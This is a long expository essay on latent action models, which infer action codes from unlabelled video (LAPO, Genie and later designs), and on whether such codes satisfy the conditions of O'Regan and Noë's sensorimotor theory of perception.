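# Latent action models as a test of sensorimotor theory

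## What sensorimotor theory requires and why unlabelled video tests it

Latent action models are machine-learning systems that learn from video with no record of the actions taken in it. For each step from one frame to the next, the model infers a compact code, called the latent action, and learns by predicting the next frame from the past frames and that code. Engineers build these models so that ordinary video can help to train robots and simulated worlds. Sensorimotor theory, which comes from the psychology and philosophy of perception, holds that to perceive is to have a practical command of how sensation changes as one moves. The models learn something that looks like a repertoire of actions, although they have never acted. This repertoire may be able to ground perception in the theory's sense, or it may only summarise what changed on the screen. The answer bears on how to understand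 the models and on whether the theory is right about what perception needs.

### Contingencies and mastery

The psychologist O'Regan and the philosopher Noë gave the theory its best-known form in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001). They treated vision as a way of exploring, and rejected the idea that seeing happens when the brain builds an internal picture of the scene. They argued that vision differs from hearing or touch in "the structure of the rules governing the sensory changes produced by various motor actions". Such a rule, called a sensorimotor contingency, is a lawful way in which sensory input changes when the perceiver moves or acts.

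A viewer stands two metres from a square window one metre on a side, facing it with eyes level with its middle. Each upright edge fills about 27 degrees of the view. The viewer then walks an eighth of a circle round to the left, staying two metres from the window's centre. The image narrows from 28 degrees to 21 and becomes lopsided, as the nearer upright grows to about 33 degrees and the farther one shrinks to about 24. Walking back reverses these changes, and stepping forward makes the image larger. If only the eyes turn, the image slides across the retina in the opposite direction and its edges bend, because the retina is curved.

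Some of these contingencies come from the visual apparatus, such as the way the image slides across the retina when the eye moves and goes blank during a blink. Others come from the object being seen. O'Regan and Noë proposed that the visual quality of a shape is the set of all the distortions it would undergo as it or the viewer moves. The set is infinite, but the brain can extract laws from it. On this account, a person sees the window as square by being ready for those changes, and doesn't need a corrected inner image with four equal sides.

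In Noë's account, the viewer sees an object's lopsided outline, or "perspectival shape", and understands how it would vary with movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015) reports that critics object that a tilted coin looks like a disc with one side farther away, and that cues such as shading, texture and occlusion already specify its depth. The objection has some bearing on video, because a recording preserves those three cues whoever held the camera.

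Mastery is a perceiver's practical command of sensorimotor contingencies, as exercised in perceiving. Few people could describe how a curved surface should appear to distort as they walk past it, but they notice when such patterns change. New glasses make the world seem to swim for a while because head movements shift the image by unfamiliar amounts. In *Précis of Action in Perception* (2006), a summary of the 2004 book, Noë finds this know-how in habits such as craning the neck, squinting and moving closer for a better look.

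A machine can have mastery too, at least in a thin sense. O'Regan and Noë give the example of a guided missile. When it turns left, the target's image shifts right in its sights, and when it slows, the image shrinks. A working guidance system adjusts to these changes and so has mastery of them for the job of tracking aircraft. A broken one still registers the images but doesn't use them properly. Mastery depends on the job, so the same missile at a funfair, where it should lunge and frighten people, would need mastery of different laws. To have visual awareness, a creature or machine must also use its mastery in thought and planning. For latent action models, the issue is the more basic one of whether they have mastery at all.

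### Reafference and exafference

An image can slide across the retina because the eye turned or because the world moved. von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950), in *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, built a theory of the nervous system on this difference. Reafference is sensory change that the organism's own movement causes, and exafference is sensory change with any other cause. Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, stress that the distinction is between causes of sensory change, not between sense organs. For example, a jellyfish's tilt-sensing organ responds both when the animal swims and when a wave tips it over.

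In the classic account, a brain distinguishes image motion caused by its own eye movements from motion in the world by keeping a copy of each command it sends to the muscles and adding that copy to the incoming signal. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's worked example, an eye turns 10 degrees to the right. The command copy is +10 and the image shift is −10, so the sum is zero and the world looks still. If the eye muscles are paralysed and the person tries to make the same turn, the copy is still +10 but the image shift is zero, which leaves a sum of 10. The scene then seems to jump in the direction of the attempted movement, as Helmholtz reported in the nineteenth century. The image itself did not change, so a recording of it would look the same as one made while the person sat still.

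Simple cancellation is probably not the full explanation. People fail to notice when a scene shifts by up to 30 per cent of the size of an eye movement, although an accurate subtraction would reveal the shift. The distinction does not depend on cancellation. Jékely and colleagues argue that reafferent sensing evolved in animals before circuits for tracking their own commands.

Whether a change in a video counts as reafference depends on whose movement is meant. If a woman wearing a head camera opens a drawer while a cat walks past, the shifting view and the sliding drawer are approximately reafference for her, and the cat's movement is exafference. A camera on a tripod would record the effects of her action, but not what she saw. For a model later trained on either video, everything in it is exafference, including the drawer's movement. Research on latent action models uses a different term,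 exogenous change, for change in the image that the agent of interest did not cause, so if the woman is that agent, the cat's movement is exogenous but the drawer's is not.

### Three conditions

O'Regan and Noë say that vision has two requirements. The animal must explore in a way that the contingencies govern, and it must be "tuned to" them, actively exercising its mastery of them. Dividing the theory into three conditions makes it clearer how to judge machines by it, though O'Regan and Noë don't present it this way.

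- Lawfulness: sensation depends in a regular way on movement.
- Ownership: the movement is the perceiver's own.
- Use: the perceiver draws on that dependence in what it does.

*A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran, 2013) makes the closest published division, into four notions of sensorimotor contingency. Lawfulness is the loosest of them, the "sensorimotor environment". Here the motor command *m* varies freely and the sensory state *s* follows from it, in simple cases as *s* = *g*(*m*). The function *g* depends on the body and its surroundings and holds whatever the agent is doing. Ownership is closest to the "sensorimotor habitat", which closes the loop between sensing and moving by letting the agent's internal state drive *m*. The habitat is the set of paths through sensory and motor states that such an agent can actually produce.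 Use corresponds to the two richest notions, the coordinations of sensing and moving that help with a task and the strategies that organise them by standards such as efficiency.

Even *s* = *g*(*m*) relates two quantities, and a video contains only values of *s*. A latent action model infers a stand-in for *m*, called *z*. If *z* varies regularly with the commands that people or machines issued, the model has learned some version of *g*, but if *z* tracks the cat's movement, the model has learned a different kind of regularity. Good predictions alone therefore do not mean that a latent action model satisfies lawfulness.

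Ownership is the most open to dispute of the three. The definition refers to motor actions, which suggests the perceiver's own. But the account of shape also includes the distortions an object undergoes when it moves relative to us, and someone else may be moving it. In a related tradition, James Gibson's ecological psychology, the flow of the image provides useful information whether the body moves actively or is carried passively. Mossio and Taraborelli argue in *Action-dependent perceptual invariants* that ecological and sensorimotor theories differ substantially on the role of action, although both build on regularities that depend on action. Noë insists that perceivers can test the patterns, and so learn them, only by moving themselves, and he cites animal experiments in support.

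That is a claim about learning. *Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach* finds that the theory mostly doesn't explain how a perceiver's coordinations change over time, and uses Jean Piaget's developmental psychology to fill that gap. A definition of mastery doesn't specify how it is acquired. Someone who credits a model with mastery gained by watching therefore contradicts Noë's view of learning, but may not contradict the definition.

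Noë claims that perceivers understand how movement changes sensation, but he denies that perception exists to guide action. This understanding is different from knowing how to grab what they see, so patients who see objects well but reach for them badly are not a counterexample. The theory also does not imply that paralysed people are blind, because they can usually move their eyes and head, and they still have a practical understanding of what movement would do. A perceiver may therefore meet the theory's condition while doing very little, but it is harder to say whether one that has never acted could meet it.

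### Why latent action models are a useful case

O'Regan and Noë open their account of vision with engineers steering a remote-controlled submarine around the wreck of the Titanic. A sea monster has scrambled the cables, so the screens make no sense and the levers do the wrong things. The engineers recover by pressing buttons and watching what changes. They can work out what each button does from the pattern of its effects, but only if they know which button they have just pressed.

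A latent action model is like a team that arrives after the dive, with the footage from the screens but no log of which buttons were pressed. Somebody did press them, so an agent caused much of the change in the footage, and the regularities that the engineers used have left traces in the images. The model has to infer from those traces how many buttons there were and what each one did. *RepWAM* (2026), which builds a system of this kind, describes a line of work that gradually turns visual change into "a substitute for missing motor labels".

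In *GeoLAM* (2026), for example, the encoder, which infers the codes, learns only from videos of people, with no robot footage, robot action labels or annotation of how the hands moved. Robot demonstrations with action labels are used only after the encoder is frozen. The people in the videos issued commands to their own muscles, but nobody issued GeoLAM's codes during filming, and the encoder moved nothing while it learned.

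This separates conditions that ordinary perceivers nearly always meet together. An infant learning how a toy looks from different sides is making the movements itself and using what it learns to get hold of the toy. A latent action model might learn the lawful relation between movement and appearance without meeting the other conditions, though some people who build these models have doubts about whether it does. Training rewards the model for reconstructing what comes next, and *Reconstructing Is Not Acting* (2026) points out that this objective does not specify which cues from the transition should go into the code. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) shows, in a simplified mathematical setting, that exogenous information from the future frame leaks into the code and takes up capacity needed to encode the action.

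Latent action models also make one of Noë's comparisons literal. On the view Noë opposes, moving contributes to seeing only as carrying a camera contributes to a photograph. It puts the camera in place, but the picture would be the same however the camera got there. A latent action model learns from video recorded by cameras it did not move. If the view Noë opposes is right, the model lacks nothing essential as a result.

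Noë's test case for a passive perceiver is an imagined deaf and blind person who has normal feeling in the skin but no sense of position or movement, and who cannot act. Noë argues that this person could not feel that an object is rectangular, because no single sensation is the feel of a rectangle, and the shape can be felt only through how sensations vary as the hands explore. Unlike this person's sensations, the frames in a video often do vary with someone's exploring, and the thought experiment does not address how much this helps a watcher who did not do the exploring.

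### Two senses of "test"

Researchers can use unlabelled video to test either a latent action model or sensorimotor theory itself. They can judge the model by the theory's requirements, checking whether its codes track executed actions, whether any of the movement was its own, and whether it uses what it has learned. They can also examine whether the success of such models shows that the theory's requirements are too strict.

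The second kind of test is hard to run. O'Regan and Noë described their theory as a general framework, closer to Faraday's redefinition of force than to an ordinary hypothesis, and said that no experiment could verify it directly. Noë does say the view would be undercut if a being could perceive without the bodily skills and sensorimotor knowledge that are supposed to constitute perception. Good frame prediction isn't enough to show this, because a defender can deny that the model perceives anything.

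Still, if a model that had only ever watched could take one view of the square window and a code for a step to the left, and produce the correct lopsided image every time, even for windows it had never seen, it would have much of the knowledge that the theory says perceivers gain by moving. A defender of the theory could still deny that the model perceives, but would need a reason other than its never having moved, since whether perception requires movement is the point in dispute. Failure would be just as hard to interpret, because a model whose codes mostly encode passing cats may show that watching is not enough, or only that its training objective was poor.

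There are three competing views of what the codes are. The first is that the structure of video, together with a tight limit on how much information each code can carry, forces the codes to line up with the real controls, so the model learns genuine contingencies from other agents' behaviour. The second is that the codes are just compressed descriptions of the difference between frames, whatever caused it. The third, the sensorimotor theorist's view, is that the codes are not contingencies for the model, however well they match someone else's actions, because the model never made the movements itself. Either of the first two can be combined with a fourth view, about timing, that the codes ground nothing during training and start to ground something only when the model, a robot or a person at a keyboard acts with them and encounters the consequences.

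## How latent action models infer actions from video

### The training loop

A latent action model consists of two neural networks trained together. The inverse dynamics model, or inverse model, takes the frames before and after a change and outputs the code *z*. The forward dynamics model, or forward model, takes only the earlier frame and *z*, and predicts the later frame. The forward model therefore corresponds to *g*, with *z* in place of the motor command.

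Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, set out the objective that recent models have in common. If *o* is the earlier frame, *o′* the later frame and *ô′* the prediction, then

*z* = inverse(*o*, *o′*)

*ô′* = forward(*o*, *z*)

and training looks for the two networks that make the average of ‖*ô′* − *o′*‖² as small as possible. This quantity is the squared prediction error. To compute it, take the difference between the predicted and the actual value of each pixel, square it, and add up the squares.

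Each training step starts with a pair of frames from a video. The inverse model turns the pair into a code, and the forward model uses the earlier frame and the code to predict the later frame. The training algorithm measures the prediction error and slightly adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce it. The code has no training target of its own, so the inverse model's weights change only in ways that would have improved the forward model's prediction.

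The forward model needs a code, *z*, because past states do not fully determine the next one. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (Garrido, Nagarajan et al., 2026) treats the next state as a function of all the earlier states and *z*, so *z* holds whatever relevant information the earlier states lack. If that is only an agent's choice of action, *z* has to supply the choice, but if leaves are also blowing about, *z* can supply their movement too.

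### A sprite on a strip of five cells

A simple example shows what training does to the codes. A video shows a sprite, or game character, on a strip of five cells. Each frame is a row of five numbers, with a 1 for the sprite's cell and 0s elsewhere. The sprite starts in one of the three middle cells and moves one cell left or right with equal probability. If it starts in the third cell, the earlier frame is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and the later is either (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 0, 1, 0).

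Without a code, the forward model must make the same prediction whether the sprite goes left or right. The prediction with the lowest average error is the mean of the two outcomes, (0, ½, 0, ½, 0), which puts half a sprite on each side. Two cells are then wrong by a half whichever way the sprite goes, so the squared error is ¼ + ¼ = ½. If the model instead always predicted one side, the error would be 0 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 1. *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (Edwards, Sahni and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a general problem in which a single prediction settles on the mean of all the transitions. For an agent that moves by −1 or +1 along a line, the mean is 0, so the model predicts that the agent will stand still, even though it always moves.

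The inverse model can now output one of two codes, A or B. Early in training, its random starting weights might lead it to output A for 60 per cent of left steps and 40 per cent of right steps, and B otherwise. The forward model's best prediction is then (0, 0.6, 0, 0.4, 0) for A and (0, 0.4, 0, 0.6, 0) for B, and the average error falls from 0.5 to 0.48. If a proportion *p* of left steps get A and the same proportion of right steps get B, the error is 2*p*(1 − *p*). At 90 per cent it is 0.18, and at 100 per cent it is zero. Making the codes more consistent always lowers the error, so training pushes *p* up to 100 per cent.

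If *p* had happened to be 40 per cent instead, the error would also have been 0.48, but training would have pushed *p* down to zero and A would have come to mean right. The final error is the same either way, so the names of the codes are arbitrary. To find out which code means left, someone has to try the codes or compare them with steps whose direction is known.

The objective doesn't require a code to keep the same meaning across the strip. Code A could stand for a left step from the second and third cells and a right step from the fourth. The forward model would still predict perfectly because it is also given the sprite's starting position. Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, recognised that a code's meaning can depend on the situation, and they limited the number of codes partly to make the inverse model reuse them across situations. As the strip shows, having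 few codes encourages consistent meanings but doesn't guarantee them.

### Why the code needs a limit

Two codes are too few to identify every cell where the sprite could end up. If *z* could be five numbers long, the inverse model could copy the later frame into it, and the forward model could output that copy. The error would again be zero, but the code would record where the sprite ended up instead of which way it moved. A step right from the second cell would get the same code as a step left from the fourth, since both end in the third.

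Schmidt and Jiang expected this from a model with no limit on its code. The danger arises because the inverse model receives the frame that the forward model is supposed to predict, which Garrido and colleagues call a leak of causality. A bottleneck keeps the leak small. A colour frame of 160 by 90 pixels takes about 346,000 bits to store without compression, while a choice among eight codes takes 3 bits. The inverse model therefore has no room to repeat anything that the forward model could work out from the earlier frame.

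Both networks receive the earlier frame, so a useful code needs to carry only the difference between the two frames. Schmidt and Jiang reason that in a deterministic environment, the agent's own action is a highly efficient description of that difference. Their central hypothesis is that heavy compression may therefore produce codes with the structure of the real actions. This holds on the strip because the only unknown there is the choice between left and right. In other videos, whether it holds depends on how much else changes between frames.

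### Types of bottleneck

Vector quantisation restricts the code to entries from a list, called a codebook. The inverse model outputs a vector of continuous values, and the quantiser replaces it with the nearest codebook entry. If the entries were −1 and +1, an output of 0.8 would become +1. A small change in the output usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so the rounding step provides no useful gradient for training. The usual remedy is to ignore the rounding when passing gradients back to the inverse model.

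A model can have a very large number of discrete codes. Schmidt and Jiang's system, LAPO, divides each code into eight parts and picks each part from 64 entries, which allows 64⁸ combinations (about 280 trillion, or 48 bits). When they removed the quantisation, the prediction error fell considerably, but the game-playing programs that learned from the codes did worse. The extra information helped predict the next frame but did not make the codes more useful for acting.

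A second approach is to give *z* far fewer numbers than the frame has. In the simplified model that Zhang and colleagues analyse, where both networks are linear, a code of eight numbers can correct the prediction in at most eight independent directions. The limit is looser with more flexible networks, because a single number with enough decimal places could in principle store a whole frame. Such an encoding is hard to learn in practice, and designers often add one of two further limits.

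Sparsity is one of them. The objective penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *z*, so the inverse model leaves most of them near zero and uses only a few for any one transition. But the inverse model could also lower the penalty by making every number a thousand times smaller, and the forward model could multiply them back up. Garrido and colleagues prevent this with extra terms that keep the codes from shrinking and make each number vary enough from one transition to another. *OneLA* (2026), a model from Alibaba and Tsinghua University, instead turns the code into a mixture of learned directions, all of length one and at right angles to each other, so that shrinking the code also shrinks its effect.

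The other limit is noise. The inverse model outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and training draws *z* at random from the bell curve they define. Suppose the codes for left and right on the strip have means of −1 and +1. With a spread of 0.1, the two codes are easy to distinguish, but with a spread of 1, a forward model that went by the sign of *z* would be wrong about one time in six. Training also adds a penalty that discourages tiny spreads. For a single number, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which comes to 0.5 for a spread of 1 and about 2.3 for a spread of 0.1. A weight, β, sets how much the extra precision must improve the prediction to outweigh the larger penalty. If β is too high, the code becomes pure noise and is useless to the forward model.

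Someone must choose how strong each of these limits is. *FlexLAM* (2026) postpones part of that choice by training a code of several tokens so that the first few are useful without the rest. A system that acts with the code can then predict only those first tokens and leave the others blank.

### LAPO: infer, imitate, decode

LAPO, short for Latent Action Policies, uses the codes to train programs that play video games. Its first stage is the training loop already described. The videos contained about 8 million frames and showed an expert program playing the 16 games of Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. Schmidt and Jiang withheld the expert's button presses from the model and could later compare them with the codes.

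The inverse model cannot play a game by itself, because it needs the frame that follows an action to infer a code for it, and a player has to act before that frame exists. In the second stage, the inverse model therefore assigns a code to every transition in the videos, and a third network, called the policy, learns to predict that code from the earlier frames alone. On the strip, if the videos showed an expert always heading for a coin on the right, the policy would learn to output whichever code went with right steps. The policy still couldn't play the game, because nothing so far connects the codes to buttons.

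In the third stage, a decoder learns which executed action goes with which code. It can learn this from a small set of transitions with action labels, if one is available. Alternatively, the policy can play the game while the decoder learns from the actions the policy takes. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program to earn more reward, then improves the decoder and the last layers of the policy at the same time. On the strip, one labelled step would be enough, provided that each code had the same meaning everywhere. LAPO needs more because its codes can mean different things in different places, but a few hundred labels help a lot.

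The model works only from images, so it places an action at the moment its effect becomes visible. If a button took three frames to have an effect, LAPO would assign the code three frames late. Schmidt and Jiang accept that the policy in such cases models the visible effects of an action rather than the action itself.

The forward model is used only in the first stage, to train the inverse model. The policy trained in the second stage doesn't use it. Garrido and colleagues note that systems that use latent actions to train robots often discard the forward model too. This matters for sensorimotor theory because the forward model has learned how the image changes with each code, whereas a LAPO policy has learned which code usually comes next in an expert's play. If a latent action model has anything like a command of sensorimotor contingencies, it is more likely to be in the forward model than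 in the policy.

### Genie: a world to play in

In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) kept the forward model, because they wanted to turn a single picture into a world that a person could play like a video game. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, collected 55 million 16-second clips of two-dimensional platform games from the internet. Filtering for quality left 6.8 million clips, or about 30,000 hours.

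Genie has three components. The first is a video tokenizer, which is trained before the other two. It compresses frames into tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024 and can turn tokens back into pixels. The second is a latent action model, which assigns each transition one of the eight codes in its codebook. Its inverse model takes the original pixels as input. When the team gave it tokens instead, the codes had less effect on the generated video, perhaps because the tokenizer had lost some detail about movement.

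The third component, the dynamics model, is a forward model that predicts the tokens of the next frame from the codes and the tokens of past frames. It has about 10 billion of the system's 10.7 billion parameters. The latent action model learns the codes using its own smaller forward model, which predicts pixels and is used only for this training. The dynamics model's errors do not affect the codes.

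During play, the inverse model can't be used because the next frame doesn't exist yet, so Genie keeps only the latent action model's codebook. The player supplies a starting picture, such as a photograph or a sketch, and picks a number from 0 to 7. Genie looks up the codebook entry with that number, the dynamics model predicts the next frame's tokens, and the tokenizer turns them into an image. The player then picks another number. At first the player doesn't know what the numbers do, and Bruce and colleagues compare finding out to learning the buttons on a new controller. Like O'Regan and Noë's submarine engineers, the player has to work out what each button does, but knows which one was just pressed.

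Bruce and colleagues chose to give Genie eight codes. More codes brought some benefit in training but made the worlds harder to play, so they kept the number small. Genie therefore did not learn the number of codes from platform games, though training determined what each code does.

### History: 2018 to 2021

The main ideas are older than either system. In *Learning what you can do before doing anything*, Rybkin, Pertsch and colleagues (2018) trained a video predictor called CLASP. They added noise to its continuous code and penalized the information the code carried. Another network merged the codes for several successive steps into one, and the model had to predict the last frame from only the first frame and the merged code. On the strip, two codes for "right" would have to merge into a code for "two cells right". Codes that described the sprite's surroundings would help little with this.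 Small additional networks then learned from a few labelled examples to translate between the codes and a robot's controls. Rybkin and colleagues compared their approach to the way babies watch adults walk for months before trying it. This comparison conflicts with Noë's claim that perceivers learn sensorimotor patterns only by moving themselves.

The method of Edwards and colleagues, known as ILPO and presented at a conference in 2019, had no inverse model. Its forward model made a separate prediction for every code, and training corrected only the prediction closest to what had happened:

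loss = min over *z* of ‖Δ − forward(*o*, *z*)‖²

Here Δ is the change from one frame to the next. On the strip, one code's prediction would drift towards left steps and the other's towards right steps. This method can fail if one code's prediction starts out closest in every case, because that code then receives all the corrections and the others never improve. Schmidt and Jiang saw this kind of collapse when they trained ILPO on many levels of a game at once. An inverse model doesn't have to pick the code with the closest prediction, because it computes a code directly from the transition that occurred.

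*Playable Video Generation* (Menapace, Lathuilière and colleagues, 2021) introduced CADDY, a system that learned from unlabelled videos of tennis, a robot and a video game, and let a user steer a new video by choosing an action at every step. CADDY split each inferred action into a discrete label for what the agent did and a continuous remainder for how it did it, such as how far the player ran to the left. Such a system could encode everything in the remainder and ignore the labels. To prevent this, CADDY defined the remainder as the difference between the observed movement and the typical movement for its label, so the action could not be recovered from the remainder alone. The training objective also rewarded the use of all the labels.

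These early systems combined the idea with other components, such as policy learning or recurrent networks. Zhang and colleagues credit LAPO with the simple pairing of an inverse model and a forward model that most later designs follow.

### Designs of 2025 and 2026

Many newer models use continuous codes. A codebook suits a game with a handful of buttons, but a robot arm can move by any amount in several directions at once. If the sprite could slide any distance along its strip, a single number could give the distance, while a codebook would have to round it. *AdaWorld* (2025) uses a continuous code for expressiveness and so that codes can be combined flexibly. Garrido and colleagues train on natural video from the internet. They also use continuous codes, of 128 numbers by default, because they found that discrete ones worked poorly on such varied material.

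Liang, Czempin and colleagues (2025) go further in *CLAM*, reporting that vector quantisation fails in robotics. Unlike LAPO, their model also trains the decoder alongside the latent action model, so a small number of action labels shape the codes from the start. This improves the robot's performance, but because the codes no longer come from video alone, CLAM's success is weaker evidence of what watching can achieve.

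The most systematic comparison, however, *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (Bu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tested 41 design choices on simulated robot tasks and found that the strength of the bottleneck mattered much more than its type. On one standard set of tasks, carefully tuned versions using noise, sparsity or quantisation each succeeded about 91 per cent of the time. Quantisation did best when the robot started from unfamiliar positions. LAPO's basic design had an average success rate of 73.3 per cent, slightly higher than six alternatives.

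The runner-up, at 72.8 per cent, did not pair inverse and forward models as LAPO does. It took the difference between the visual features of two successive frames and trained a network to compress and restore that difference. These compressed differences were nearly as useful here as codes from the full training loop. But all the robots later learned from labelled actions, which may have reduced the effect of differences between the codes.

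The other main change is to have the forward model predict more abstract features of the next frame instead of its pixels. When a model predicts pixels, each visible change counts according to its size and brightness, so a flickering background can count for more than a moving finger. Garrido and colleagues take the features from V-JEPA 2, a network already trained on video, and keep it frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed. *Reconstructing Is Not Acting* also predicts frozen features, but drops explicit limits on the code's capacity. Its inverse model instead uses a small set of learned queries to pick out the parts of the image where relevant features have changed. In its experiments, a plainer model reached the lowest reconstruction error but did worse at planning, so low error is a poor guide to the quality of the codes.

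Features can also be learned during training, but the network could then represent every frame by the same features. The forward model could predict these perfectly, so the codes would not need to carry any information. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, point out that features describing only a motionless background would have much the same effect. Their model learns a compact description of each frame, and an additional training objective requires each description to distinguish its frame from others moments earlier or later. A motionless background looks the same in all of these frames, so the description has to include something that changes, ideally the agent's posture.

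*From Video to Control* (2026), a survey of methods for teaching robots from video, concludes that bottlenecks push the code towards a compact description of the transition, but that whether the code resembles an action also depends on the space in which the model predicts and on how engineers later connect the code to real controls. If the model predicts features that leave out blowing leaves, encoding the leaves does not improve its predictions. The same is true of a small finger movement that the features leave out, even if someone made it deliberately.

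The newer designs have not replaced the older ones. *OneLA* has a continuous code of 32 numbers but still predicts pixels. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) predicts pixels and also quantises, picking each of the eight parts of its code from 128 entries. Its two frames are three time steps apart, and its decoder turns each latent action into a sequence of three commands.

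## The case that the codes recover real controls

The most optimistic view is that a latent action model can find, from video alone, the controls that the people or programs in the video were using. Engineers have argued for this and tested it. Whether recovered controls would amount to knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies is a separate philosophical question.

### The shortest description of a change

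The engineering argument starts from a deterministic world, where the present state and the agent's action determine the next state. If the forward model receives the whole present state, a code that identifies the action is enough to predict the next state perfectly, however many pixels change. In a game with eight buttons, pressing one may scroll the entire screen, but 3 bits are enough to identify the button.

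The code has to distinguish all eight buttons only if each has a different effect. Suppose the sprite stands at the left-hand end of its strip, where pressing "left" does nothing. Pressing "left" and pressing nothing lead to the same next frame, so the code doesn't need to separate them. The shortest description therefore specifies only the action's visible outcome. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* found that such overlap is common in a simulated robot task. For 95 per cent of the outcomes it sampled, a search found at least two substantially different sequences of commands that led there.

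Short codes don't guarantee constant meanings either. Because A can mean left or right from each of the sprite's three starting cells, 2³ = 8 assignments allow perfect prediction, but only two of them give A the same meaning in every cell. Under those two, the forward model needs a single rule, such as "A moves the sprite one cell left and B moves it one cell right", while the other six need an exception for one of the cells. The argument therefore needs a preference for simple rules as well as short codes. Schmidt and Jiang appeal to this kind of simplicity, citing formal theories of induction. The difference is small on the strip, but a model of a real game would have far more to learn if it needed a separate rule for every situation. Theorists have since proved that recovery is possible under certain conditions, but the first evidence for it came from experiments.

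### LAPO on 16 games

Schmidt and Jiang had kept a record of which buttons the expert pressed in LAPO's training videos, so they could compare the codes with the real actions. They plotted the inverse model's output for each transition, before quantisation, in two dimensions using UMAP, a method designed to keep similar points close together. They coloured each point by the button the expert had pressed.

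In seven games, including Miner, Maze and BigFish, the points formed well-defined clusters that matched the buttons. In five others, including CoinRun and Ninja, the pattern was more fragmented. Schmidt and Jiang connect the difference to how much of the level is visible. In the fragmented group, the view follows the character, so each step brings in scenery that the earlier frame didn't show. The forward model can't predict that scenery, so the code has to include it along with the action. This fits the argument about short descriptions, according to which the action is enough only when nothing else about the next frame is unknown.

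Even the games with tidy clusters didn't have one cluster per button. BigFish had four per button, probably because the same press has different effects in different parts of the game. A two-dimensional plot is also only a rough guide to how the codes are arranged, because each code is 128 numbers long.

In LAPO's headline results, policies fine-tuned with reinforcement learning reached the expert's level on average within 4 million frames of play and beat the expert in nine of the 16 games. Programs that learned from scratch reached 44 per cent of the expert's level in the same number of frames. This is strong evidence that the method is useful, but weaker evidence that the codes recover real controls, because the LAPO policies had already imitated an expert, whereas the others had to discover good play for themselves. Reinforcement learning can also make up for faulty codes.

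Schmidt and Jiang ran another test without reinforcement learning, keeping the policy fixed and training only the decoder. With fewer than 256 labelled transitions, the policy and decoder together matched programs that had learned from 4 million steps of play.

### Why the decoder's blindness matters

This decoder receives only the code. If it also received the screen image, it might learn which button suits which scene and rely little on the code. Without the image, all its information about the button has to come from the code.

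A decoder that sees only the code also does badly if a code's meaning varies. Suppose A means left when the sprite starts from the second or third cell, and right when it starts from the fourth. If all three starting cells are equally common, the decoder's best strategy is to always answer "left", which is correct two times in three. A decoder that also saw the sprite's position could be correct every time. The results of LAPO's decoder improved with more labels but levelled off below those of the version trained through play. Schmidt and Jiang think the likely reason is that some codes mean different things in different situations.

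LAPO's codes, however, can hold 48 bits, enough to describe some of the situation as well as the action. In BigFish, the decoder could learn that all four of a button's clusters stand for that button. The decoder's success shows that the button can be recovered from the code, but not that the model found a single code for each button.

### Genie's eight codes

Genie's codes hold only 3 bits, so they can carry much less information about the situation. Bruce and colleagues report that each code nevertheless kept its meaning from one picture to another. In one demonstration, they started from four different frames of platform games and applied the same code five times in a row. Depending on the code, the characters moved left, moved right, jumped or stayed still. A smaller model, trained on robot videos without action labels, had codes for down, up and left that worked from three different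 starting frames. The platform-game model could also move characters in photographs, hand-drawn sketches and computer-generated images, which looked quite unlike its training videos. The team selected these examples, and its numerical measure of controllability records how much the codes alter the video, not whether they do so consistently.

The team ran a quantitative test on CoinRun, a game almost certainly absent from the internet videos used to train the inverse model. They used the model to assign codes to an expert's play, then trained a policy to predict those codes from the frames. To turn codes into button presses, they built a lookup table of the buttons the expert had pressed when each code occurred. During play, the policy chose a code and the program picked a button from the matching list.

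With as few as 200 labelled samples from the expert, this player solved as many levels as one trained directly on the expert's button presses. The table had at most eight entries, so there were about 25 samples per code. It contained no information about the screen, so if a code had meant "jump" on some levels and "left" on others, its list would have mixed the two and the player would often have pressed the wrong button.

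However, a player can evidently solve levels in this game despite a fair number of wrong presses, since Bruce and colleagues mention that the comparison player did better when 10 per cent of its actions were random. The test therefore supports the claim that the codes had roughly the right meanings, but it doesn't show that every code matched a button.

In *Jasmine*, Mahajan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a small version of Genie and trained it on CoinRun. When they followed the published method, the generated videos deteriorated. The videos were faithful when they placed the codes in front of the video tokens instead of adding them to the tokens' values. They also trained a version on the true actions instead of inferred codes, and it performed comparably, which suggests that the inferred codes were about as useful as the true actions for predicting this game.

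### Newer results

Researchers have since learned more about what scores like LAPO's and Genie's measure. In *LAFP*, Lyu, Bu and colleagues (2026) returned to all 16 Procgen games and changed how the policy learns from the codes. LAPO's policy minimises squared error, so if an expert at a junction might go either way, it predicts an average of the two codes. A forward model without a code predicts two half-sprites for the same reason. LAFP's policy instead turns random noise into one of the plausible codes in a few steps.

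LAFP succeeded in 62.6 per cent of episodes on average, compared with 54.4 per cent for a baseline that imitated the codes in the older way. The gap was much larger in Miner, where LAFP succeeded in 87.0 per cent of episodes and the baseline in 31.8 per cent, with the same codes and with both policies frozen before the decoder was trained. A policy can therefore fail even when the codes contain what it needs, so some of the poor scores in this field may be weak evidence about the codes.

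About 10 per cent of the transitions had action labels that helped to shape LAFP's codes, so its scores do not test learning from video alone. When Lyu and colleagues used the labels only for the final decoder, the average score fell to 52.3 per cent. The effect varied greatly between games. Success in Maze went from 99.8 to 98.0 per cent, so video alone was nearly enough to learn the codes there, but success in BossFight fell from 55.0 to 0.8 per cent.

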